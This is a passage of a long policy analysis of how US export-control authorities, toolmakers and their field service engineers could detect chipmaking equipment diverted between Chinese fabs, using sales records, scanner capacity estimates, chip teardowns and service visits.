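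Images can still disprove some declarations. Suppose a buyer says it installed an etcher in Building A in March, but an image from April shows that the building is a steel frame with no roof. The tool cannot be working there. It may be in storage, as tools often are during construction, or in another fab. The image does not show which, but it gives the seller and BIS a reason to ask the buyer where the tool is.

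Once a published picture of a bridge is circulating in the industry, a supplier to the mature building will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to ask about the connection. The picture can therefore stop a sale even if it doesn't prove that anyone misused a tool. Patel and colleagues wanted BIS to go further by updating the Entity List every month, checking what stands near each listed fab, and repeating end-use checks after installation.

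### No public record of a transfer between neighbours

No known public source documents a transfer between neighbouring lines at any of these sites. Patel and colleagues ask whether readers believe that nothing crosses the SMIC bridge, but they do not identify any wafers that crossed it, or trace any tool from Pengjin to PXW or from Pensun to SMIC. The House Select Committee on the CCP warned that Chinese companies could divert general-purpose tools from one fab to another, but gave no example of neighbours doing so.

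This absence is only weak evidence that sharing does not happen. The fab's own software records a wafer's route, and the people who could see that record work for the fab or under strict confidentiality. Satellite images would look the same whether or not the bridge carried 7 nm wafers.

SMIC, Huawei and the Chinese government are not known to have replied publicly to the study. The two companies also did not respond to Nikkei Asia's questions in 2026. When SMIC first faced Entity List restrictions in 2020, it said that its operations complied with the rules and that it had no business connected with military uses, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Inclusion in US Trade Blacklist to Blight Its 10nm-and-Under Chip Businesses*. That general denial came almost four years before the study and does not address the bridge.

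The nearest official findings concern purchases by one organisation for another. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed a research centre in Beijing and SMIC's research company in Shanghai, saying that they "have acquired or attempted to acquire U.S. tools or components" that might support advanced production at listed companies' fabs. This wording includes failed attempts, and the bureau did not say that any tool had reached an advanced line.

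A case from September 2025 is more direct. BIS listed the Chinese firms GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC Northern, a listed SMIC company in Beijing, according to *U.S. Adds Two Chinese Firms to Export Control List* (2025), a report on the Chinese business site TMTPost. This supports the view that listed fabs have used other companies to obtain tools. But GMC and Jicun acted as suppliers, so the case does not involve a mature fab lending its machines to the building next door.

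## What purchase records and finished chips can reveal

Toolmakers know how many machines each Chinese customer has bought. An analyst with their sales figures can estimate how many wafers those machines could process and compare the result with the capacity the buyer declares. A laboratory can also cut open a finished chip and measure how advanced its manufacturing process was. Either method can cast doubt on a claim that a fab makes only mature chips, without anyone entering the fab.

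### Seventy per cent of ASML's immersion scanners

The fullest sales figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP. Over 11 months it gathered data from ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, which together supply an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data cover fiscal 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. They include the companies' revenue from China and their largest customers there, as well as the number of machines ASML sold. The committee assumed the companies' figures were accurate.

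The published results sort sales by customer and type of machine, not by building. ASML's sales show the sharpest change.

| China's share of ASML's lithography sales, by units | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

ASML (2025) reported selling 125 immersion scanners worldwide in 2023 and 129 in 2024. China's share was therefore about 56 machines in 2023 and 90 in 2024. McGuire also put the 2024 figure at 90, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and called the purchases stockpiling.

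Since ASML's total hardly changed, sales to the rest of the world must have fallen from about 69 to 39. This fits what some toolmakers told the committee. When customers outside China cut spending in 2023, these toolmakers said, they filled the gap by shipping Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Some of the surge may therefore reflect fabs that Chinese companies had planned before the October 2022 controls.

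The backlog is a less convincing explanation for the 1980i. Chinese orders for that model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero because of export restrictions. Some buyers were probably substituting the 1980i for machines they could no longer get. Others may have expected the 1980i to be restricted next, as it was in September 2024.

China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, from 36 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025 and around 20 per cent in 2026, according to the committee and Tom's Hardware. A drop like this would follow a period of stockpiling, but tighter licensing or faster growth in ASML's sales elsewhere could also cause it.

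### Lam's customers before and after listing

Sales records can also draw attention to a new buyer before BIS lists it. The committee's evidence that Lam's sales shifted towards such buyers is clearer when sales are measured as a share of the company's Chinese revenue. The share from customers already under restrictions fell from 29 per cent in fiscal 2023 to 7 per cent in fiscal 2024. The share from all customers under restrictions by February 2025, including the earlier ones, rose from 39 per cent to 59 per cent over the same period.

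Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives the share of Lam's Chinese revenue that came from customers restricted only after they had bought their tools. That share rose from about 10 per cent to 52 per cent, or from roughly $0.4 billion to $3.3 billion. Tokyo Electron's equivalent share rose only from about 23 to 30 per cent. Most of Tokyo Electron's sales to listed companies did not need American permission, so the contrast supports the committee's suspicion that US restrictions had pushed Lam's business towards new customers.

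The apparent shift also has more ordinary explanations. A new fab buys most of its tools in its first few years, so Lam's sales to companies such as SwaySure and Pensun would probably have jumped anyway. The committee also counts companies as restricted if they are on a Pentagon list or an investment blacklist, neither of which bars exports. The memory maker CXMT, a customer of four of the five toolmakers, joined the Pentagon list in January 2025. If Lam was one of the four, part of the shift was ordinary trade with an established chipmaker.

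### A worked example with ten scanners

Scanners are the best tools to use for estimating a fab's capacity, because they are few and expensive, and ASML publishes their speed. The calculation is:

wafers per month = scanners × exposures per scanner per month / exposures per wafer

Suppose a company has bought ten 1980Di scanners, a version of the 1980i, for a 28 nm fab with a declared capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. ASML (2015) rated the model at 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives its uptime as more than 97 per cent. One scanner could therefore make up to about 192,000 exposures in a 30-day month (275 × 720 × 0.97).

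No fab gets that much from a scanner, because the scanner also has to run test wafers, change masks and wait for batches to arrive. Suppose this fab achieves 60 per cent of the maximum, or about 115,000 exposures a month per scanner. If each 28 nm wafer needs ten immersion exposures, with dry scanners printing the coarser layers, each immersion scanner can support about 11,500 wafers a month. The fab would need five immersion scanners and have five left over.

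In 2014 the ASML executive Martin van den Brink said that 7 nm chips would need 34 immersion steps, according to a news report quoted in the forum thread *[ASML] Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. At 34 exposures per wafer, the five spare scanners could process about 17,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, enough for a substantial advanced line.

But the 60 per cent and the ten exposures are assumptions, and modest changes to them alter the answer completely. The table also includes a newer version of the machine, which processes 330 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. All three cases use 97 per cent uptime.

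| | Middle case | Cautious case | Newer scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Share of maximum exposures achieved | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Immersion exposures per 28 nm wafer | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 28 nm wafers per scanner per month | 11,500 | 5,100 | 13,800 |
| Scanners needed for 50,000 wafers | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Scanners left over | 5 | 0 | 6 |

An outsider can't tell which column is closest to the truth, but an auditor with access to the fab's records could replace the assumptions with measurements.

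### Stockpiling, slow ramp-up or diversion

Even a real surplus of five scanners would not prove that any had gone to the wrong building. The company may have bought early because it feared new restrictions, and put the extra machines in storage. It may also be equipping the fab in stages, since a new line can take a year or more to reach full output. Or it may have sent the scanners to an advanced fab, or be using them in their current building to process wafers from the fab next door.

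These explanations become easier to tell apart over time. If the fab is still ramping up, its output should gradually catch up with its equipment. If the machines are in storage, they should still be in their crates when an inspector asks to see them. If output stays flat for years and the company can't show inspectors the missing scanners, diversion becomes much more likely. But a dishonest buyer could keep a surplus from appearing on paper by declaring more mature-node capacity than it intends to build.

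By the same arithmetic, the 90 immersion scanners that went to China in 2024 could support 460,000 wafers a month at 28 nm in the cautious case and about a million in the middle case. SMIC's entire capacity in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.117 million wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results. By area, that equals about 496,000 wafers of 300 mm. One year's scanner purchases could therefore have supported 28 nm production roughly equal to SMIC's entire capacity in the cautious case, or twice that in the middle case.

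That makes McGuire's charge of stockpiling plausible, but memory makers were buying machines as well as logic fabs. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC also rely heavily on ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT's output would grow from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to around 350,000 by the end of 2026. If each wafer needs 15 immersion exposures, that growth alone would occupy about 40 scanners. The committee's figures may also include machines for foreign-owned fabs in China, such as SK Hynix's DRAM fab in Wuxi.

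SMIC's figures show why company-wide capacity is a poor check on individual fabs. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its capacity grew by about 9,000 wafers a month (300 mm equivalent). In the middle case, that growth would require less than one immersion scanner if it was all at 28 nm and nearly three if it was all at 7 nm, but the total does not show which node was added. SMIC also reported using 97.3 per cent of its capacity, which suggests that few installed tools were idle. This does not rule out a stockpile, because scanners in a warehouse are not counted in capacity.

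Small diversions are the hardest to detect. An advanced line making 3,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, similar in scale to the one Huali reportedly planned at Fab 6, would need 102,000 immersion exposures a month, which one scanner could provide in the middle case. An estimate that can be off by five scanners in a batch of ten is too imprecise to show that one is missing.

Import figures will also become less complete as China builds its own scanners. SMIC has been running a Chinese immersion scanner since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which also discussed a report of five more machines. The gap is small for now, since five is less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 ASML supplies worldwide in a typical year.

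### How a teardown identifies a process

A teardown starts with a product that anyone can buy, usually a phone. Analysts remove the processor, photograph its circuits and cut thin slices through it. They measure the spacing of the transistors and wires under an electron microscope, then compare it with the spacing in known manufacturing processes. This method doesn't depend on the chip's marketing name or the manufacturer's cooperation.

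Teardowns revealed SMIC's 7 nm production before the company acknowledged it. In 2022, analysts found that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip on a 7 nm process. Such chips repeat one simple circuit many times, so this could have been little more than a trial. The Kirin 9000S, which Huawei put in a smartphone in 2023, was much stronger evidence because it was a complex processor in a mass-market product. SemiAnalysis compared one of the Kirin's cores with the same core design in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a more advanced process, and found that their performance and power use were about equal.

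The next major step was the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. Observers had disagreed about whether it was made with a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of the 2023 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question by measuring the chip. SMIC had made it without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, using a new process called N+3. This process is based on SMIC's 7 nm technology and is denser, but it is still much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

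In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030 and compared it with a chip made on TSMC's N6 process. They calculated a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 process and 107.7 million for N6. N+3 is therefore slightly denser than N6, which uses EUV, but it is more complicated to manufacture.

Their measurements also show how much the process relies on tools other than the scanner. The finest wires have a pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) of 32.5 nm, and their shape is consistent with quadruple patterning, in which deposition and etching turn each printed line into four. The scanner would have printed lines at a pitch of 130 nm, or a half-pitch of 65 nm. Any immersion scanner can do that easily, and an inspector who saw only the printed pattern could mistake it for mature production.

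The next layer of wiring is a harder test. Its wires are 38 nm apart and appear to come from double patterning, so the scanner had to print a half-pitch of 38 nm. ASML lists the 1980Di's resolution as 38 nm. A 1980-class machine could therefore have made the chip, but the wiring doesn't prove that one did, because newer immersion scanners can print the same lines.

A chip gives only indirect evidence of the light used to make it. Ahmad and Wagner say their cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but not one wavelength from another. Sales records help identify the wavelength, since ASML reported selling no EUV machines to China in 2022 to 2024.

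TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* goes further by reconstructing the full set of masks and the type of lithography used for each layer. This could improve the scanner calculation, because an analyst could count the immersion exposures for N+3 instead of relying on a forecast from 2014. However, knowing the type of lithography doesn't identify the individual scanners used.

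### From the chip back to the building

A teardown can prove that a manufacturer has made at least some chips with an advanced process, but which manufacturer made them is less certain. The chip's dimensions are a better guide than the brand name, because each manufacturer's process has its own combination of spacings and cell sizes. Huawei's name on a processor doesn't establish who made it, since Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese companies, according to SemiAnalysis.

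Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+3 process and the earlier N+2 process to Hua Hong at the government's direction. If Hua Hong copies them closely, a future teardown may show that a chip was made with N+3 but not which company made it.

Tracing a chip to one building is harder still. The finished chip carries no record of the machines that processed it, and the markings on its package usually refer to a later stage of production. For example, a code on one memory package in the Mate 80 Pro Max showed that it was assembled in week 45 of 2025.

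The Kirin 9030 also has eight upper wiring layers that are coarse enough for a single immersion exposure, with wires 80 to 148 nm apart. If SMIC had sent the wafers across a bridge to a 28 nm building for those layers, the chip would probably look the same. The measurements therefore make such sharing technically plausible but can't show whether it happened.

A teardown's value for determining location depends on what the manufacturer has already admitted or others have established. SMIC South in Shanghai is known to have 7 nm lines, so a teardown of another advanced SMIC chip would reveal little about the company's other fabs. If analysts could trace a 7 nm chip to a company that had declared all its buildings mature-node, they would know that at least one declaration was false, but they would need other evidence to identify the building.

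Counting finished chips could show how much advanced capacity a company has, but public estimates vary widely. For Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips in 2025, the committee cites a US government estimate of no more than 200,000 and an outside estimate of 800,000 for one model.

Even a reliable count might not expose a few diverted scanners. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so roughly 450 fit on a 300 mm wafer. If half of them work, making 10 million processors a year takes about 3,700 wafers a month. At 34 immersion exposures per wafer, that is slightly more than one scanner can handle in the middle case. Two would be more than enough even if N+3 needs 50% more exposures, and China received 90 immersion scanners in 2024.

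## What field service engineers see, and how they became monitors

A finished chip carries no record of the scanner that printed it, but the scanner's maker often has staff working beside the machine. Field service engineers install, calibrate and repair tools inside customers' fabs, and can return for as long as a tool runs. ASML has around 10,000 customer support staff worldwide, according to its *Customer support*, while the United States may have only one full-time export control officer in mainland China. The 180-day limit on official inspections doesn't apply to the engineers. But the fab decides whether to let them in, the toolmaker pays them, and enforcing export controls isn't their job.

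### From the crate to the repair call

Field service engineers' work starts when the tool arrives. KLA, which makes inspection and measuring equipment, requires in its *Hardware Sales Terms* that one of its representatives be present when the customer opens the crate. A customer that opens it alone loses its warranty and any claim that the delivery was incomplete. The toolmaker's engineers then usually assemble the machine, connect it to power, gases and cooling water, and prepare it for acceptance testing.

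In an acceptance test, the customer checks that the new tool performs as the contract promises. Intel's test of ASML's newest extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, for example, required 175 wafers an hour and an overlay of 0.7 nm, according to *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (Van Gerven, 2025). A toolmaker that takes part in the test knows which machine is running in which room, and how well, while an invoice shows only where the buyer said the machine would go.

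After that, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to maintain and calibrate tools and change parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article on a bill in Congress. ASML says a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. It stores spare parts near its customers, delivers more than 99 per cent of requested parts within 24 hours, and uses diagnostic software to predict failures.

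Each of these jobs can give the toolmaker different information, though customers may restrict what engineers see.

| Task | Serial number | Position | Condition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Read from the nameplate | Seen directly | New, or signs of earlier use | None yet |
| Acceptance testing | Filed with the results | Seen directly | Speed, accuracy and defects | The performance that the fab wants |
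| Calibration and maintenance | Checked against service history | Any move since the last visit | Wear and drift | Running hours, perhaps wafer counts |
| Repair | Checked against service history | Any move since the last visit | Broken parts, unofficial parts, tampering | Error logs, if the fab shares them |
| Supplying parts without a visit | Whatever the fab puts on the order | Delivery address only | Rate of wear | Rough level of activity |
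| Remote diagnostics | Reported by the software | The customer's network, not the room | Faults and performance | Data that the fab agrees to share |

An engineer can tell almost at a glance where a tool is, but finding out what it is used for is harder. Engineers can do much of their work with test wafers, and the fab can clear away its own wafers and masks before an engineer arrives. ASML's applications specialists probably learn more, because they gather information from customers to tune machines to their production needs. If a fab had bought a scanner for 28 nm chips but kept asking for tighter overlay than those chips require, a specialist would have reason to ask why. A fab that used the scanner only for the coarse layers of a 7 nm chip would not need to make that request.

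Orders for parts can show roughly how heavily a machine is used. Suppose a scanner's light source fires 6,000 pulses a second during exposures, and one of its modules wears out after 40 billion pulses. If the source fires 30 per cent of the time, the module lasts about 257 days. A fab that orders a new one every four months is using the scanner about twice as much, and a fab that says the scanner is in storage has no reason to order one. But if the fab owns two identical scanners, the order doesn't show which one received the part.

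Remote diagnostics can identify a machine without a visit, but they cannot by themselves show which building on a campus it is in. It is unclear how much data leaves Chinese fabs. *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* (Baazil and Koc, 2025), a Dutch book about ASML, reports that ASML employees told Dutch officials they could shut down EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. That would require some connection to those machines, but ASML may not have a similar link to older scanners in China.

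A toolmaker can also learn from the absence of service requests. If ASML delivers a scanner and nobody asks for it to be installed, or a machine drops out of the service records after years of regular visits, it is probably in storage, out of use or maintained by someone else. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ASML denied a US suggestion that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Service records are one kind of evidence that could support such a denial.

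Engineers may also notice machines that their own company did not sell, including Chinese tools that do not appear in Western sales records. Patel and colleagues write that Chinese fabs often place a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, to help the Chinese maker catch up.

### Moving a scanner to another building

The relocation company NSTAR described how specialists move chipmaking tools in Compound Semiconductor's *Productively Managing Equipment Relocations* (2016). For an immersion scanner, the process would look roughly like this:

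1. Engineers record the scanner's "fingerprint", which includes its current performance, its latest test results and a copy of its software.
2. They drain the water, flush out any remaining gases, and disconnect and cap the supply lines.
3. They separate the scanner from its light source and from the track, the neighbouring machine that coats and develops the wafers. They then brace the delicate parts, label the loose ones and crate everything.
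4. Another team prepares the new room, which needs a floor that barely vibrates, the right supply lines and space for the light source.
5. The engineers reassemble and level the scanner, let its temperature settle, align the light source with the optics and calibrate the wafer tables.
6. They print test patterns and compare focus and overlay with the fingerprint. The fab then requalifies the scanner for each layer it will print, because it has to line up with patterns from a different set of machines.

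A move like this could keep a scanner out of production for weeks or months. At ASML's figure of €1,000 a minute for unexpected downtime, four weeks would cost about €40 million. A planned move should cost less, but a fab would still need a strong reason to make one.

Chipmakers sometimes have reasons to move a tool. Intel moved an EUV scanner from a fab in Oregon to Ireland some months after moving the matching track, according to Chen's forum post *Intel moves EUV litho track and scanner from Oregon to Ireland*. ASML sells a relocation service that covers planning, engineers, materials and the rental of special tooling. If a fab uses the service, ASML knows both the old address and the new one.

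It is unclear whether a Chinese fab could move an immersion scanner without ASML. Local engineers could probably crate and transport it. Restoring an overlay of about 1.6 nm would be much harder because it requires special tooling, software and calibration procedures. Even if they succeeded, the next fault they could not repair would bring an ASML engineer to the new building, unless the fab found someone else to fix it.

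Many other tools are easier to move without the maker. NSTAR helped to move more than 70 tools from Israel to Singapore, using the same engineers at both ends, and removed another 100 from a closed fab in Taiwan. Semilab's *General Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2023) leave it to the buyer to move a new tool into place before testing. The simplest equipment can be back in use within days. According to Utah Nanofab's *Update for Group 1 of Tool Move* (2013), a university laboratory expected its mask-writing machine to be available again about a week and a half after being disconnected for a move. A production fab has stricter standards, but it could probably move cleaning benches, furnaces and stand-alone measuring instruments with its own staff, and many etchers with a contractor's help.

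Some toolmakers use their warranties to discourage this. One of KLA's divisions excludes products that a customer has moved without written permission. ESI, a smaller toolmaker, won't cover failures caused by anyone other than its own engineers installing or removing a machine. These terms give the customer a reason to call the maker, but they matter little once the warranty has expired or if sanctions already prevent the maker from honouring it.

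Service visits are therefore much better for tracking scanners than for tracking simpler tools. This is a serious gap because SMIC's most advanced processes depend heavily on etching and deposition tools.

### Monitors without an appointment

Service engineers became monitors of Chinese fabs, without any government appointing them, because US rules depend on which building a tool is in and what is made there, and US officials rarely enter those buildings. An engineer's knowledge can also count as the employer's, so what an engineer notices during a repair can change what the employer may lawfully do next.

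Suppose the chipmaker that moved its American etcher from Building A to Building B in October reports a faulty pump in November. The engineer who comes to replace the pump finds the etcher in Building B. The toolmaker now has good reason to believe that its customer made an unlicensed transfer, so it is not allowed to repair the machine. But the regulations do not generally require it to tell BIS, so it could turn down the job and leave BIS unaware of the move.

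Wuhan Xinxin's suppliers have a much clearer duty: they must tell BIS where they install tools and whether the fab later uses them for advanced chips. They will often depend on service staff for that information. Suppliers of other Chinese fabs generally have no similar duty.

The Dutch government could demand similar reports, because its licences cover maintenance as well as exports, according to a Reuters explainer in BusinessLIVE (2024). It is unclear whether the licences oblige ASML to report where its engineers find each machine. ASML can export and maintain some older equipment without a Dutch licence.

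ASML considers it the government's job to decide who should receive its products. In October 2025 the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked the company about five shipments to Chinese customers with alleged links to the defence industry. ASML replied in November that it never shares information about other companies or customers, and that a supplier cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should be subject to export controls. This answer to journalists does not rule out confidential disclosures to officials, and ASML and the other four large toolmakers did give customer data to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

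ASML's position is partly reasonable. An engineer can see where a scanner is but may not know which building the buyer declared, what the licence allowed, or whether the US government considers the building advanced. To recognise a misplaced machine, the engineer or someone at headquarters would need a list matching each serial number to its authorised building. But the engineer's limited knowledge is a weak excuse for not keeping one, since the toolmaker already has the serial numbers and addresses.

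No known public account describes an engineer finding a tool in the wrong building and reporting it. The nearest example is an unverified story about a different kind of misuse. Wccftech repeated a report that Chinese engineers had taken apart an ASML scanner to try to copy it, broken it and called ASML for help, and that ASML's staff then realised what the engineers had been doing. If the story is true, a repair call exposed something the customer would have preferred to hide, and the customer called only because it could not fix the machine itself.

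### American engineers left and others stayed

McGuire told Congress that all US companies halted on-site and virtual support at advanced Chinese fabs when the US restrictions on servicing tools there began in October 2022. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost their engineers' visits and any remote data from machines they had spent years installing. McGuire's testimony is the main public account of the withdrawal, but he doesn't describe what the companies could see before they left or say whether they reported it to BIS.

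The break may have been less complete than his account suggests. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that Lam could not send a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could legally sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced fab if no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. They added that Applied Materials and KLA used their Singapore factories the same way. So non-American staff or contractors could have been working on American-brand tools in advanced fabs after the American engineers had gone. BIS narrowed this route in December 2024 with its Footnote 5 rules.

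The withdrawal did not stop advanced production. Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor less than a year later, and by 2025 SMIC had a denser process. The withdrawal may have made production slower or more expensive, but there is no public information on yields or downtime that would settle this. SMIC's progress also does not show how a fab would cope without any foreign support, because Dutch and Japanese companies remained.

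According to McGuire, engineers from allied countries were still on site at advanced Chinese fabs in November 2025, including those of SMIC and Huawei. Export Compliance Daily's *US Pushing Allies to Stop Servicing Advanced Chip Tools in China* (2024) reports that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, had already said in March 2024 that the United States wanted allies to stop servicing certain advanced tools under contracts signed before its 2023 rules. At the time, ASML had licences to service most of its Chinese customers until the end of the year. In August the Dutch government reportedly decided not to renew some of the licences covering ASML's best immersion scanners, according to Van Gerven's *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (2024).

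The restrictions now appear to be narrower than that report suggested. ASML may provide basic maintenance but not substantial upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. Fudzilla, drawing on the Financial Times, gives the limit as a 1 per cent increase in throughput, with no upgrades to overlay. The throughput limit amounts to fewer than three extra wafers an hour on a scanner that processes 275. An engineer can therefore restore a scanner to its original performance but can do very little to improve it. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, could end allied maintenance at advanced fabs, but Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reported that this was still only a threat at the end of November 2026.

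### Keeping watch or cutting off support

The engineers who can see inside advanced fabs also keep them running, and McGuire thinks the visibility does not justify that help. He told Congress that China probably could not go on using its ASML immersion scanners without ASML's service, and that with this service it might maintain its 7 nm production for the foreseeable future. He wants BIS to rely on General Prohibition 10, the rule against dealing with items after a known violation. BIS would announce that advanced Chinese fabs had probably obtained equipment unlawfully or would make chips unlawfully. It could then require any company, including a foreign one, to get a licence before servicing machines there.

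Predictions of how quickly the fabs would decline vary. Paul Triolo, an American expert who spoke to Reuters, described a gradual decline over weeks or months. Patel and colleagues thought that if the United States stopped both sales and service of all equipment with American content, existing fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, if they were working at all. ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect the tools to be unusable within a year. None of them had a precedent, because as of 2024 nobody had tried to run an advanced ASML machine without ASML's help.

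China would probably also keep much of the expertise. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China locally, and subcontractors do some of the work. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to stay if their employers leave, and to maintain the same machines for higher pay. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. Reuters reported in 2024 that there were no known alternatives for the most specialised lenses and lasers. ChinaTalk names a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, as a possible supplier of light sources, but thinks China would struggle most with lithography.

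If fabs did rehire the engineers, a service ban would stop outsiders from seeing the machines, but many of the same people would still maintain them. How much this matters depends on the building. SMIC South is already known to make 7 nm chips, so servicing scanners there mainly helps production. In a fab that claims to make only 28 nm chips, the engineer may be the only outsider who would notice that a scanner had disappeared, and the production the engineer supports is lawful if the claim is true.

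A ban limited to advanced fabs would therefore preserve the more useful part of what engineers can see. If a company secretly moved a scanner from Building A to Building B, an engineer who still serviced Building A could report an empty space, but only someone inside Building B could read the serial number and confirm where the scanner went. If the company instead sent 7 nm wafers to Building A across a bridge, the engineer would find the scanner where it belonged and might notice only that it was in heavier use than expected.

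The ban would also make it more important to identify advanced fabs correctly. If BIS wrongly treated an advanced fab as mature, foreign engineers would keep maintaining its tools. If it made the opposite mistake, it would remove the engineers who could have shown that the fab was complying.

### The alleged offer from ASML

In November 2025, Baazil and Koc's book made this trade-off a public controversy in the Netherlands. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book describes how the Dutch government agreed in January 2023 to restrict exports of ASML's more advanced immersion scanners. Until the restrictions took full effect, an informal agreement limited how many machines ASML would ship. The book alleges that ASML exceeded the limit, which angered Washington and embarrassed the Dutch government.

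The United States also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines already in China. According to the book, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, proposed that the company keep servicing them and have its engineers report on developments inside its customers' fabs. The book quotes a senior US official's description of the idea, that ASML "could be Washington's eyes and ears in China", which may not be how Wennink put it.

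ASML denied the story in its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), calling any reference to an offer to act for a government "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It also denied knowingly breaking any agreement with the Dutch or American governments, and said it had warned the authors before publication that the book contained highly inaccurate statements.

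Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Baazil and Koc, both former Bloomberg journalists, say they spoke to more than a hundred people, most of them anonymously, and never based an important revelation on a single source or on one side alone. ASML did not cooperate with the book, but they found their own sources inside the company. A critical opinion piece in Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, claimed Koc had privately admitted that the US government deliberately leaked him information for some earlier ASML stories. That claim rests on one writer's memory of a conversation, and it does not show that this particular story was leaked or false. But American officials could have had their own reasons for telling this story, so it matters more that the sources are anonymous.

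ASML's denial is also narrow. It covers only the claim that the company offered to act for a government, not what engineers routinely report to ASML or what ASML tells the Dutch authorities when it applies for a licence. Even if Wennink made the offer, there is no public evidence that Washington accepted it or that any engineer sent a report.

The story could still affect what engineers get to see. A Chinese fab that suspects them of reporting to Washington can escort them to a single machine, screen off the others and withhold its logs. It may also train its own staff to do more of the work.

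### Why an engineer might say nothing

Toolmakers have a financial interest in staying on good terms with the fabs. Servicing brings in about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue, according to Reuters, and up to 25 per cent for some companies, according to ChinaTalk. China accounted for roughly 16 per cent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters report in Euronext's *China starts production home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The advanced fabs probably provide only a small part of those sales. In 2024 Wennink said that a service ban would affect only a few Chinese fabs and would not significantly change ASML's outlook for 2025 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. The larger commercial risk is that other Chinese customers would stop trusting a supplier that had informed on one of them.

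Field service engineers normally have to keep what they see confidential, because a fab's recipes and yields are among its most valuable secrets. An engineer could show that a scanner had moved by reporting only its serial number and building, which would reveal much less than copying production logs.

Chinese law makes even a simple report risky. The 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. Since 2023, the definition of espionage has included providing foreign organisations with documents or data that affect national security, a category broad enough to worry anyone who works in an advanced fab. A 2017 law requires organisations and individuals to cooperate with Chinese intelligence agencies, so officials could also question engineers about what their employers had asked them to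 look for.

Most of this risk would fall on local staff. ASML's job advertisements require candidates to be legally eligible to work with US-controlled technology, but ChinaTalk doubts that this leads the company to hire many foreigners for service jobs in Shanghai. An engineer who lives there could face questioning or prosecution over a report that a manager in the Netherlands requested. A toolmaker could reduce the danger by recording locations in ordinary service paperwork instead of asking engineers to judge whether a customer had broken the rules. Engineers would still be at risk if the company then passed the records to Washington.

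Fabs can also bypass the toolmaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have obtained wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems for ASML scanners on secondary markets, some from machines that dealers had dismantled abroad. Independent engineers then fitted the parts inside the fabs. ASML responded that it complies with the law and does not support upgrades that take machines beyond permitted performance.

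These upgrades make ASML's records less reliable, because a scanner may no longer perform as it did at the last official visit. An ASML engineer who later repaired the machine would have a good chance of spotting an unfamiliar wafer stage. If independent engineers take over the repairs as well, ASML may never find out that the machine was upgraded or moved to another building.

ASML also makes its customers less dependent on it by training their engineers to diagnose faults and maintain machines, and by providing manuals and software through an online portal. This makes commercial sense for both sides, since a fab can fix a small fault without waiting for ASML. A large, experienced chipmaker such as SMIC can probably do much of the routine work itself and call ASML only for the most difficult repairs.

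## Investigations of tools said to have gone astray

Very few investigations of misplaced tools have become public. Three of the best known concern aircraft machine tools that ended up in the wrong Chinese city in the 1990s, ion implanters shipped to SMIC without licences, and an EUV scanner that US officials feared had reached China in 2026. None involves a chipmaker moving a tool between buildings on one campus, but they show who noticed a problem, what evidence they had and how long it took.

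### A machining centre that nobody had built

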